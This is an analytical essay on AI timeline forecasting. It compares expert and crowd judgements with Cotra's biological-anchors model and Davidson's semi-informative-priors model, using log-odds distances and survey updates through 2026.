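# Why judgement-based AI timeline forecasts sit close to inside-view models

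## Forecasting advanced AI from inside and outside views

Forecasts of when advanced artificial intelligence will arrive come either from explicit models, which compute a date from stated assumptions, or from people's judgement. In January 2023 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, compared prominent examples of both. The leading model of computing costs gave even odds of arrival by 2052, while the leading model of how often long research efforts succeed put that point after 2100. The human judgements clustered around the earlier date, several of them ahead of it, rather than falling between the two.

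### What the forecasts are about

Transformative AI (TAI) is AI that changes society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, a definition that leaves open what the system can do. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is defined by ability, as AI that matches humans across a wide range of tasks. Forecasters disagree on how wide the range must be and which humans to compare against, so a date for AGI means little unless the forecaster states the threshold. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, set a high threshold of programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. AI might meet that standard some years before society changed much, or change society without meeting it. Epoch AI still put forecasts of TAI and AGI in one table, with a warning that they concern slightly different things.

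A forecast of this kind spreads probability over many years. People usually summarize it with the median date, the year by which the forecast gives a 50% chance of arrival, but this leaves out much of the forecast. For example, someone who gives a 10% chance by 2036 and 20% by 2100 has a median after 2100, but may still think the next decade is worth worrying about. A forecast that gives more than a 50% chance that the relevant kind of AI never arrives has no median date.

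A judgement-based forecast is one that a person states, or that someone pools from a group, without computing it from an explicit model, though the forecasters may well have read the models. Epoch AI describes the models as roughly "prior-forming" and the judgements as "posterior-forming". A prior is a probability held before some body of evidence comes in, and a posterior is the probability afterwards. On that description, judgements should differ from any single model, so it is puzzling that they are so close to one of the two leading models and so far from the other.

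### The inside view and the outside view

In the 1970s, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky pointed out that people can predict an outcome from the particulars of the case or from how comparable cases turned out. In a 1993 paper, Kahneman and Dan Lovallo called the first approach the inside view and the second the outside view. For example, a couple planning to add a room to their house take the inside view if they list the jobs, guess how long the builder needs for each and add up the weeks. They take the outside view if they ask how long other extensions in the street took. The neighbours' figure is usually longer and more accurate. Kahneman and Tversky called the optimism of planners who don't consult comparable cases the planning fallacy.

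Nobody has built advanced AI before, so an outside view has to rely on the record of something else, such as past technologies or research programmes in other sciences. Choosing that record requires judgement, and different records lead to different forecasts.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on AI forecasting, thought the labels "inside view" and "outside view" had stopped being useful. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), he listed the things he had heard people do in the name of each. His outside-view list included reference-class forecasting, which takes the frequency of an event in similar past situations. It also included extrapolating a trend, mixing several methods by intuition, deferring to a crowd, nudging an estimate to offset a suspected bias, and simply distrusting anything that sounds like science fiction. Kahneman and Lovallo had used the term only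 for consulting "the statistics of a class of cases chosen to be similar in relevant respects". Kokotajlo estimated that around 20% of current uses involve reference classes. He objected that the evidence that reference-class forecasting improves forecasts supports only that method, but someone who says something "seems unlikely on the outside view" may be claiming that support for a hunch. He wanted people to drop both terms and name the method they are using.

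The 20% is an impression, and Kokotajlo's lists come from what he calls fuzzy memory of hundreds of conversations. But the computing-cost model in Epoch AI's comparison, which Ajeya Cotra built, supports his point without any counting, because it appears on both lists. Kokotajlo observes that it is an inside view compared with extrapolating economic growth, and an outside view compared with deferring to Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic. The distinction can still be useful if the comparison stays fixed, and Epoch AI keeps it fairly consistent. Its inside-view models use detailed data on things like computation and algorithms, while its outside-view models use broad base rates. In that sense, Cotra's model is inside-view and Davidson's is outside-view.

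His warning applies more strongly to the human forecasts. A forecaster who reports taking "the inside view" may have studied trends in computation, but the inside-view list also includes picturing a scenario in detail and trusting a few admired people. These are very different reasons for choosing a date near Cotra's.

### Biological anchors

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a draft report written at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, Cotra (2020) asked when a developer could afford enough computation to train a transformative model. The computation used in training, the process in which an AI system learns from many examples, is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Nobody knows how many FLOP a transformative model would take, so Cotra treated the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and asked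 how much computation went into "training" it.

The question has no single answer, and each reading of it is an "anchor". One reading counts the brain's activity from birth to the age of 32. Another counts the activity of every nervous system since the first neurons, on the theory that evolution was a long search which ended in the human brain. The anchors to which Cotra gave most weight take only the brain's processing power from biology and work out the training bill from the behaviour of existing neural networks. The formula is

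training FLOP = F × H × K·P^α

F is the computation the model performs per "subjective second", the time in which it handles as much data as a person does in a second. Cotra's central figure is 10^16 FLOP, ten times her central estimate for the brain, because artificial designs may be less efficient. P is the number of parameters, the values adjusted during training. She put it at about 3 × 10^14, slightly below the number of synapses in a human brain. K·P^α is the number of learning episodes a network with P parameters needs, and researchers estimate K and α from theory and from smaller networks.

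The remaining variable, H, is the effective horizon length, which is roughly how much data it takes to tell whether a small change made the system better or worse. Predicting the next word of a sentence may require only about a second of data. If a skill's results show only after months of work, each learning episode is far longer, and the compute needed for training rises in proportion. Cotra considered values from one subjective second to several subjective years plausible and called H her biggest source of uncertainty.

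Epoch AI, in an explainer of the report, gives these central estimates for the computation required with the algorithms of 2020:

| Anchor | What it counts | Central estimate (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Brain activity from birth to age 32 | 10^28 |
| Neural network, short horizon | Brain-like processing power, H up to about 17 minutes | 10^32 |
| Genome | Brain-like processing power, as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10^33 |
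| Neural network, medium horizon | The same as the short horizon, H from 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same again, H from 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 |
| Evolution | Activity of all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 |

For scale, training Google's 2022 language model PaLM took about 2.5 × 10^24 floating-point operations. Cotra combined the anchors into one probability distribution, weighting them by her own judgement, and left some probability for the case where every anchor is too low.

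So much for the computation required. It falls over time, because better algorithms get the same result from fewer operations; on Epoch AI's account Cotra had the requirement halving every two to three years, up to a limit that varied by anchor. The computation that a developer can afford meanwhile rises. It is the product of spending and computation per dollar. Cotra had the price of computation halving about every two and a half years until it had fallen a millionfold, and spending on the largest training run doubling every two years after 2025 until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. The model's date is the first year in which

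spending × FLOP per dollar ≥ FLOP required in 2020 ÷ improvement in algorithms since 2020

To illustrate how the date is calculated, suppose, with invented numbers, that a transformative model needs 10^9 times more computation than anyone can afford today, and that better algorithms, cheaper hardware and larger budgets together shrink that gap tenfold every three years. A factor of 10^9 is nine tenfold steps, so the model becomes affordable in 27 years. The invented pace is fairly close to Cotra's. Her three rates add up to about 1.3 doublings a year, or a tenfold step roughly every two and a half years, before any of the limits take effect.

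The arithmetic also shows that large errors in the compute requirement move the forecast date relatively little. If the requirement is a thousand times larger than supposed, the date in the illustration slips by nine years. The lifetime and evolution anchors differ by thirteen orders of magnitude, but if compute grows tenfold every three years, their dates are 39 years apart. Exponential growth therefore turns large uncertainty about the requirement into a few decades of uncertainty about the date. That range widens once limits on prices and spending begin to slow the growth.

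In Cotra's model, the probability for a given year is in effect the share of the distribution of requirements that lies below what a developer could afford by then. Epoch AI reports the result as about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, with a median of 2052.

These estimates concern money and hardware, and using them to forecast the arrival of TAI requires the assumption that transformative AI probably follows once somebody can pay for the computation. Karnofsky, one of Open Philanthropy's founders, states this assumption in his plain-language account, *Forecasting transformative AI*. A developer also needs researchers, experiments and a way to let the system attempt tasks like scientific work a vast number of times, and any of these could be the main obstacle. A better idea could also make most of the computation unnecessary. For such reasons, Karnofsky, in *"Biological anchors" is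 about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, uses the model to limit the range of reasonable beliefs and does not think it identifies the most likely year. He would be mildly surprised to see no transformative AI by 2060, because the model projects that developers will by then be able to afford almost any training run that anyone has thought necessary.

The model also depends less on biology than its name suggests. Epoch AI's later model, the Direct Approach, keeps the same treatment of investment, hardware prices and algorithmic progress, but bounds the computation required using scaling laws, which describe how a network's performance varies with the computation used to train it. The retrospective *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that the report's account of progress through scale has held up well, but that a date in the 2050s "no longer seems plausible". It places current discussion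 between the late 2020s and the 2040s. If that is right, the inside-view model's forecast was too late.

### Semi-informative priors

Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, asked what probability a person deliberately ignoring most evidence about AI should give to AGI by some later year. In this thought experiment, the person has been isolated since 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop that marks the start of AI as a field. Once a year they learn how much effort and computing power went into AI research, and that nobody has yet built AGI.

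Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession is a classical answer. If all we know is that the sun has risen on each of the past N days, the rule gives a probability of (N + 1)/(N + 2) that it will rise tomorrow. This is equivalent to assuming one success and one failure before the first observation. If each year of AI research is a trial, the 64 failures up to 2020 give a 1/66 chance of success in the next year and about a 20% chance in the sixteen years to 2036.

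Davidson rejects that 20%, for a good reason. The same rule implies that in 1956 AGI had a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance within ten. Ambitious research projects do not behave like that, and a rule that starts out so hopeful stays too hopeful even after decades of failure. His repair is to choose the starting point. Let the chance of success on the first trial be 1/k, where Laplace in effect has k = 2. If one keeps Laplace's single imaginary success, the chance of success on the next trial after n failures becomes

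1/(k + n)

The chance of failing again is therefore (k + n − 1)/(k + n). To find the chance of failing m times in a row, multiply m such fractions, each with k + n one larger than the last. Every numerator after the first cancels the denominator before it, and what remains is (k + n − 1)/(k + n + m − 1). So the chance of at least one success within m more years is

1 − (k + n − 1)/(k + n + m − 1)

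Davidson's central value for the first-trial probability is 1/300. With k = 300, n = 64 and m = 16, the formula gives 1 − 363/379, or about 4%.

The estimate depends mostly on the choice of k. The chance of AGI by 2036 is about 9% if k is 1/100 and 1.5% if k is 1/1000. The failures since 1956 have much less effect. They lower the chance for the next year only from 1/300 to 1/364, because someone who expected a long wait learns little from 64 years of waiting. Davidson points out that sceptics who put the chance of AGI by 2036 well below 5% cannot justify this by the record of failure alone. Within his framework, they must have expected before the research began that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

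Davidson chose k by comparing AGI with several reference classes. For ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build, his eleven successful examples took a median of 75 years. After adjusting for the failures this list leaves out, he got a conservative estimate of 1/300. Inventions that transformed work and society have been rare enough to suggest an upper bound of 1/130. Notable mathematical conjectures, which have the best data but resemble AGI least, have been resolved at a rate of about 1/170 a year. Davidson calls all of these arguments fairly weak. This outside view still depends on judgement, since somebody has to decide what AGI resembles.

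A trial can also be defined as a fixed percentage increase in total researcher-years, rather than as a calendar year. This raises the central estimate for 2036 from 4% to 8%, because the field is growing fast and fits more trials into each year. If a trial is a fixed percentage increase in the computation used for the largest systems, the estimate is 15%, though that version also gives half its weight to a later starting date. Davidson combined the versions, assigned a small probability to AGI being impossible, and arrived at about 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other inputs that he found plausible gave estimates from 1% to 18% for 2036.

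### Why the computing-cost model gives earlier dates

In Epoch AI's table, the biological anchors and semi-informative priors models give similar probabilities of advanced AI by 2030, at 8% and 6% respectively. By 2050, the probabilities are much further apart, at 47% and 11%.

In Cotra's model, affordable computation grows towards the amount needed for advanced AI. That amount is uncertain, but affordable computation passes through most of the plausible range within a few decades, and each year of growth brings it closer to the rest. The rule of succession does not model progress towards a requirement. Each year without success lowers the chance of success in the next, so the probability is spread over a very long period. With k = 300, the formula puts the median in 2383, 363 years after 2020, and takes more than three thousand years to reach 90%.

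Even with a more optimistic k, the median wait from today is always longer than the wait so far, because setting the formula equal to one half gives m = k + n − 1, and k is always greater than 1. After 64 failed years, the median date cannot fall before 2084, however easy AGI looked in 1956. This limit applies when trials are calendar years and the formula assumes a single imaginary success. Trials counted in computation can arrive much faster. But the 15% figure for the computation-based version depends on forecasts of computing prices and spending that Davidson took from Cotra's draft, so the outside view's higher estimate rests partly on the inside view.

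Epoch AI interprets the long tail as worlds in which advanced AI takes centuries because it depends on several breakthroughs that nobody has yet foreseen. Inside-view models instead extrapolate inputs whose growth is already understood, so on this reading the disagreement is about whether those inputs are enough. Cotra's model allows for a long wait, with 22% of its probability beyond 2100, but it has no term for a missing idea. Davidson's framework leaves out any evidence of how close AI systems have come to AGI and how fast they are improving, which he grants some people will consider the most important evidence. He offered his result as a prior for others to update. Someone who accepted his 8% in 2021 and then watched AI systems improve would have had reason to move away from it, but the framework doesn't specify how far.

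## How close the judgements are to the models

Epoch AI's staff trusted biological anchors and semi-informative priors most in January 2023, but Epoch AI also reviewed three other models. The insights-based model assumes that AI requires a certain number of major discoveries. It counts past discoveries at least as significant as LSTMs, a 1990s design for neural networks that process sequences, fits a straight line to the count since 1945, and extends the line until it reaches the required number. The phase-transitions model builds on Robin Hanson's work on the few times the world economy shifted to a much faster mode of growth, and estimates how many times the economy must double before the next shift. Both are outside-view models, like semi-informative priors. The last is an inside-view model of a different technology, the simulation of a scanned human brain on a computer. It forecasts the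 first year in which there will be adequate hardware, the money to pay for it, good enough scanning and enough neuroscience to run the simulation.

The other side of the comparison consists of five judgements. In 2022 the research group AI Impacts invited 4,271 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences to take a survey, and 738 of them gave forecasts. In October 2022, 314 people had forecast the date of AGI on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions. Eight members of Samotsvety, a team with strong results in forecasting contests, also submitted dates. The other two judgements are Cotra's personal forecast, which she revised in 2022, and Karnofsky's forecast.

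| Forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median | Staff weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Models** | | | | | |
| Biological anchors (inside view) | 8% | 47% | 78% | 2052 | 0.50 |
| Semi-informative priors (outside view) | 6% | 11% | 20% | after 2100 | 0.28 |
| Phase transitions (outside view) | 3% | 8% | 21% | after 2100 | 0.16 |
| Insights-based (outside view) | 4% | 8% | 15% | after 3000 | 0.03 |
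| Whole brain emulation (inside view) | 1% | 25% | 88% | 2064 | 0.03 |
| Models pooled | 8% | 27% | 54% | 2089 | |
| **Judgements** | | | | | |
| Samotsvety | 28% | 60% | 89% | 2043 | 0.40 |
| Metaculus | 29% | 63% | 83% | 2039 | 0.23 |
| Cotra, personal forecast | 15% | 60% | 97% | 2040 | 0.17 |
| Karnofsky | 24% | 44% | 67% | 2060 | 0.12 |
| AI Impacts survey | 12% | 40% | 74% | 2059 | 0.08 |
| Judgements pooled | 25% | 57% | 88% | 2045 | |

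The weights come from eight Epoch AI employees. Each rated how likely a model's assumptions and method were to be essentially accurate, and how likely a forecaster was to be well calibrated on this problem, meaning that things the forecaster calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. The table shows the average of their ratings.

Few of the forecasters gave a probability for every year in the table. Epoch AI filled the gaps by fitting a gamma distribution, a lopsided curve with a long right tail, to the points each forecast supplied. The curves don't always pass through the listed points. Averaging the listed model probabilities directly gives 6%, 29% and 51%, whereas Epoch AI got 8%, 27% and 54% by averaging the curves.

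The forecasts also concern different milestones. AI Impacts asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Cotra and Karnofsky forecast TAI. Samotsvety forecast a system that could pass an adversarial Turing test against a top-5% human who can consult experts. Judges in such a test try to expose the machine by questioning it. A machine might pass this kind of test years before it can do every job.

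### Distances in log-odds

Epoch AI described the judgements as "skewed towards agreement" with the inside-view models but did not put a number on the agreement. Percentage points would be a poor measure, because moving from 1% to 6% takes far more evidence than moving from 50% to 55%. A better one is the difference in log-odds, where

log-odds(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

By Bayes' rule, a given piece of evidence shifts the log-odds by the same amount whatever the starting probability. The distance between two forecasts in log-odds therefore measures how strong the evidence must be to move someone from one to the other. Moving up by a distance of d takes evidence that is e^d times as likely if advanced AI arrives by the date in question as if it doesn't.

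The pooled judgement for 2050 is 57%, which has log-odds of 0.28. Cotra's biological anchors model gives 47% (log-odds of −0.12) and Davidson's semi-informative priors model gives 11% (−2.09), so they are 0.40 and 2.37 away from the pooled judgement. Someone who began with Cotra's model would need only fairly weak evidence to reach the pooled judgement, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.5, compared with nearly 11 for someone who began with Davidson's.

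| Year | Pooled judgement | Distance from biological anchors | Distance from semi-informative priors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% | 1.34 | 1.65 |
| 2050 | 57% | 0.40 | 2.37 |
| 2100 | 88% | 0.73 | 3.38 |

The gap of 0.40 is smaller than the spread among the judgements, since the AI Impacts survey and Metaculus are 0.94 apart for 2050. All five judgements for that year are also closer to Cotra's biological anchors model than to Davidson's semi-informative priors. Karnofsky's is 0.12 from Cotra's model, the survey's 0.29, Samotsvety's and Cotra's own 0.53, and Metaculus's 0.65. All five are at least 1.6 from Davidson's model.

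For 2030, by contrast, the two models are only 0.31 apart, so asking which one the judgements resemble is not very informative. The pooled judgement resembles neither. Moving to it would take a likelihood ratio of 3.8 from biological anchors and 5.2 from semi-informative priors.

The judgements are therefore close to Cotra's model for the middle of the century but not for the next few years, where the gap is more than three times as large. If the forecasters had simply copied her model, they would also have given its near-term figure of 8%.

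### Why averaging the models does not give the judgements

Blending the five models, which include both kinds, cannot produce many of the forecasters' probabilities, because a weighted average cannot be higher than the highest number in it. The highest model probability for 2030 is 8%, but the judgements range from 12% to 29%. For 2050 the highest model probability is 47%, but Metaculus, Samotsvety and Cotra are all at 60% or more. Averaging odds instead of probabilities doesn't help, because a weighted average of odds cannot exceed the highest odds either.

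The 2050 figures from the AI Impacts survey (40%) and Karnofsky (44%) could be blends of the models, but very lopsided ones. In a mix of only the two leading models, biological anchors would need 81% of the weight to match the survey and 92% to match Karnofsky. The same mixes give about 8% for 2030, below the survey's 12% and far below Karnofsky's 24%.

Epoch AI's staff disagreed considerably about how much to trust each model. One employee gave biological anchors a weight of 0.14 and another gave it 0.83. Applying the eight sets of weights to the models' listed probabilities for 2050 gives pooled forecasts from 16% to 41%. The same people's weights on the judgements give 54% to 59%. The choice of whose weights to use therefore affects the pooled model forecast much more than the pooled judgement, but the two ranges do not overlap.

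Epoch AI concluded that people's overall forecasts reflect "a lot of information or reasoning" that none of these models contains. It could not tell whether the forecasters gave the models little or no weight, or accepted their reasoning but used different numbers. It thought most forecasters probably took an inside view based on recent progress in machine learning and trends in research inputs.

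Two cases offer some direct support for this. Cotra kept her own model, raised her probability that scaling up current methods would be enough, and lowered her bar for what counts as transformative. Those changes moved her median from 2052 to 2040, though part of the move reflects a change in what she was forecasting, because she lowered the bar. Samotsvety's dates became much earlier between its first forecast and the one in the table, and Epoch AI names an overall shift from outside-view to inside-view models as a large factor. For the other judgements, the review has less information on whether or how the forecasters used the models to reach their dates.

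### How much five judgements can show

Five forecasts are a small sample, and they are not independent of the models. Cotra built biological anchors, and Karnofsky drew on several of the models in the table. Leaving out their forecasts makes little difference. Without Cotra's, the pooled judgement for 2050 is still 57%. Removing Karnofsky's as well raises it to 59%, which increases its distance from biological anchors from 0.40 to 0.48.

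Epoch AI also pooled the two groups by different formulas. It took a linear average of the models, reasoning that they rest on rival assumptions and that each weight can represent the chance that one set is right. For the judgements it used the geometric mean of odds, a standard way of combining forecasts that each already take everything into account. The gap between the groups doesn't come from this difference in formulas, though in principle it could have. A linear average of the judgements still gives 57% for 2050, and the geometric mean of odds puts the models at 24%, slightly further from the judgements.

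The fitted curves are a bigger problem, at least for Karnofsky. He published three probabilities: more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. Epoch AI fitted his curve to only the last two, and it reaches 10% in 2024 and 24% in 2030. Epoch AI warns that the curve misses important parts of his view. If he had, say, 12% in mind for 2036, his figure for 2030 could have been no higher than the one in Cotra's model. Excluding Karnofsky's, four judgements clearly exceed every model for 2030.

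The judgements in Epoch AI's table also look more uniform because of which forecasts it included. Epoch AI chose forecasts that came with a detailed explanation and were easy to express as probabilities, which excluded Kokotajlo's, for example. The table also omits superforecasters, people with a record of high accuracy on short-run questions, whose median forecast breaks the pattern. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), the median superforecaster gave a 21% chance of AGI by 2050, according to Convergence Analysis' *Timelines to Transformative AI*. That is nearer to semi-informative priors (0.77) than to biological anchors (1.20).

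Differences between the milestones are harder to correct for. A forecast about an easier milestone should give an earlier date, so some of the 0.40, and some of the larger gap in 2030, may reflect what the question asked rather than views about how AI will develop. Definitions seem unlikely to explain the distance of 2.37 from Davidson's model, though, because the AI Impacts survey used one of the most demanding definitions and was still 1.69 away.

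### The comparison in 2026

AI Impacts has repeated its survey, and the date has moved past the one in Cotra's model. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press account of the latest round, the median date for HLMI has changed as follows:

| Survey year | Median date for HLMI | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
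| 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

The first three rounds are comparable because their questions were nearly identical, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). The 2023 round, with 2,778 researchers, was the largest survey of its kind at the time (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). For the latest round, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and analysed 1,580 answers. The researchers answered in December 2024, but the results came out in September 2026, so the 2042 forecast was already 21 months old when it was published. The same researchers put the automation of all occupations at 2098.

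Four years before Cotra circulated her draft, the AI researchers in the top row of the table gave a median of 2061. An earlier survey, which Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013, produced a median of 2040 for what they also called high-level machine intelligence, as Convergence Analysis notes. Her report cannot have caused either answer. People were already choosing mid-century dates without a model of computing costs to guide them, so a survey median near 2052 is only weak evidence that respondents had absorbed her model's reasoning.

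A newer panel expects longer timelines. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI scientists, people in industry, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters about AI. Its results for April and May 2026 appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The report defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A footnote defines it more loosely, as a system that beats top human performance on "the vast majority" of non-physical work tasks. The panellists estimated when more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists.

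The median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of happening before 2100 and, if it does happen by then, put the median year at 2050. Superforecasters also said 80%, with a median year of 2047. The condition matters when comparing these years with the models' medians, which are unconditional. Together, the experts' numbers imply a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80%). The experts also gave a 75% chance by 2065 under the same condition, or 60% without it, so their unconditional median falls somewhere in the late 2050s. This is approximate, because the median answers to two questions need not describe any one person's view.

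The panel also answered a question closer to the definition of TAI, about where AI would fall on Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale. The scale ranks technologies by their effect on society, with agriculture as an example at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. Experts on average gave a 24% chance that AI would reach level 9 by 2040 and 11% that it would reach level 10. That is a 35% chance of an impact at least comparable to agriculture's, while their AGI dates imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, so the AGI dates alone give a calmer impression of the panel's views. The two figures don't strictly conflict, because the milestones differ and an average is often higher than a median when a minority gives large probabilities.

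Metaculus forecasts are earlier than those in either survey. On 26 July 2026, its list of AGI questions gave October 2032 for the "first general AI system" and August 2028 for "weakly general AI". These questions are based on thresholds of ability, some of which include robotics, and do not require a panel to agree.

Individual forecasters who explain their reasoning can also show how close judgements are to the models, though each is only a single case. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% probability by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. The main argument is an extrapolation of the growing length of tasks that AI systems can complete. The forecast includes very late dates partly as "an attempt to leave space for the Outside View argument". This forecaster therefore uses both views, but the outside view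 affects mainly the tail of the forecast.

The models have changed too. On its default inputs, the Direct Approach, Epoch AI's successor to biological anchors, gives a 70% chance of TAI by 2050 and a median of 2036 (*XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*). Those inputs extend historical trends and do not represent the overall views of Epoch AI's staff. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, also finds that models based on computation now have central estimates in the 2030s. Language models drafted most of the review and the researchers checked and revised it, so it is best treated as a guide to the range of estimates. Other recent work, such as the AI Futures Project's model, is designed to include AI systems speeding up AI research.

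There is no comparable reason for outside-view forecasts to move. With Davidson's calendar-year trials and his central value of 1/300, the chance of AGI by 2050 was about 8% as of 2020. It is now about 6%, because six more years have passed without AGI and less time remains before 2050. Defining trials by computation instead would give a higher figure.

| Forecast | Made | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
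| Metaculus | July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | 2028 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "First general AI system" | 2032 |
| Astral Codex Ten | 2026 | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 2034 |
| Direct Approach, default inputs | after biological anchors | TAI | 2036 |
| AI Impacts survey | December 2024 | HLMI | 2042 |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AGI, non-physical work | 2047, if before 2100 |
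| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | AGI, non-physical work | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Biological anchors | 2020 | TAI | 2052 |
| Semi-informative priors | 2021 | AGI | after 2100 |

Metaculus's date for the first general AI system is close to those of the newer compute-based models and slightly earlier than the Direct Approach's, much as the judgements of 2023 gave earlier dates than biological anchors. The AI Impacts survey's date is six years later than the Direct Approach's and ten years earlier than that of biological anchors. It is hard to say which of these two models the survey's respondents would be closer to now, since they answered almost two years ago.

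The LEAP experts are far from the newer models. Their implied 40% for 2050 is 0.29 from the original biological anchors but 1.25 from the Direct Approach, only somewhat less than its distance of 1.69 from semi-informative priors. The claim that judgements are usually more aggressive than inside-view models was reasonable in January 2023, but it no longer describes this panel.

An early AGI date need not come from extrapolating computation, as a small poll suggests. The news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers online in October 2026, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports the results. The poll defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained human, including tasks outside its original training. About 22% said it already existed, and another 44% expected it within five years. Yet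 52% thought it required a fundamental breakthrough, so at least 18% combined a very early date with the assumption that gives outside-view models their long tails. The poll was small and its sample uncertain, so it is weak evidence about researchers in general.

The definitions also don't explain why the LEAP experts give a later date than the researchers AI Impacts surveyed. HLMI covers physical tasks as well as desk work and requires machines to be cheaper than people, whereas LEAP leaves out physical work and tolerates a cost five times higher. Both differences should make HLMI arrive later. LEAP's comparison with a 90th-percentile professional makes its milestone harder to reach, and waiting for most of the panel to agree could add some delay. But the LEAP date is also conditional on AGI arriving this century, which makes it earlier, and the panellists had seen over a year more of AI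 progress. LEAP's date is still eight years later, probably more because of who answered and how the question was put than because of the stated milestone.

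## Forecasters responding to evidence of AI progress

The simplest explanation of the pattern in January 2023 is that forecasters were responding to evidence, without bias. They had watched machine learning improve for several years, came to trust models built on its inputs more than models built on base rates, and chose earlier dates. Epoch AI thought this likely and expected it to account for much of the difference between the judgements and the models. If so, updating on the evidence should produce numbers similar to the forecasters', and later events should justify the weight they gave it.

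### An example of updating

Suppose a forecaster trusts biological anchors and semi-informative priors equally. The models give probabilities of 47% and 11% for 2050, so the forecaster starts at 29%. AI systems then improve quickly, and the forecaster considers this progress three times as likely if the inside-view model is right as if the outside-view model is right. By Bayes' rule the odds between the models go from 1:1 to 3:1, which puts a weight of 75% on the inside view. The new probability for 2050 is

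0.75 × 47% + 0.25 × 11% = 38%

The evidence triples the odds in favour of the inside-view model but multiplies the odds of advanced AI by 2050 by only 1.5, because even that model gives a 47% chance of arrival by then. More evidence of the same kind could therefore raise the forecaster's probability to at most 47%, which is below the pooled judgement of 57%.

To reach 57%, a forecaster therefore has to change the inside view itself or add another hypothesis. If the inside view has a weight of 75%, its probability for 2050 has to rise from 47% to 72%, and if it has a weight of 90%, to 62%. A forecaster could justify these figures by assuming that advanced AI needs less computation than Cotra's model supposes, that algorithms improve faster, or that a less demanding definition of advanced AI is appropriate, like the one Cotra adopted in 2022. A forecaster could also add the hypothesis, which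 neither model contains, that AI systems will speed up AI research enough to give a 90% chance of arrival by 2050. Giving that hypothesis a weight of a little over a third raises the forecast from 38% to 57%.

These extra beliefs needn't be a sign of bias, because progress that favours the inside-view model over its rival is also evidence about the model's inputs. If a system does more with a given amount of computation than expected, the anchors with small computation requirements become more plausible. A forecaster who adjusts only the weights on the two models ignores this evidence about the inputs.

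The extra beliefs account for nearly all of the gap between the 7% forecast for 2030 and the pooled judgement of 25%, because the same shift of weight raises the forecast only to 7.5%.

The factor of three is made up, and the models can't be used to calculate a real one. Davidson's framework leaves out how capable AI systems are, so it doesn't give a probability of fluent chatbots appearing in 2022. The forecaster has to imagine what the seventh decade of AI research would look like in a world where AGI takes centuries. If fluent chatbots seem just as likely in that world as in one where AGI comes sooner, the factor is 1 and the weights don't change. People who follow the field closely disagree about such things. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the white paper on the LEAP surveys, attributes about half of the variation in forecasts to differences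 between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty.

### Samotsvety's update in January 2023

At Epoch AI's request, Samotsvety met on 21 January 2023 to revise its forecast, and it published its reasons. According to Samotsvety (2023), its previous forecast had been 32% within twenty years (by late 2042) and 73% by 2100. The new averages were 31% by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100. (Epoch AI's table has slightly different figures because of its curve-fitting.) The update has no figure for 2042, but the members' median years averaged 2041, so the probability by late 2042 had risen from 32% to roughly 50%. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of about two would justify a change of that size.

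The members' medians varied widely around the average. Six of the eight were between 2034 and 2039, and the other two were 2050 and 2060.

Samotsvety attributed the change partly to its members having had more time to think, including about whether they were hearing a skewed selection of arguments. Members had also spent a lot of time using the latest AI systems, had seen other people build applications on them, and knew that Microsoft was negotiating to invest billions more in OpenAI. Some still gave substantial weight to semi-informative priors and Laplace's rule, but the group as a whole had moved towards "more direct considerations", such as how AI progress might look year by year and how likely a slowdown or a war over Taiwan was.

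Epoch AI summarized this as a shift from outside-view to inside-view models, which oversimplifies slightly. Imagining the coming years and allowing for a possible war is an inside view in the loose sense that Kokotajlo complained about, but it doesn't involve calculating when computation becomes affordable. The shift may explain why Samotsvety's dates moved that winter, but the group's earlier forecast of 73% by 2100 was already close to the 78% from the inside-view biological anchors model and far from Davidson's 20%.

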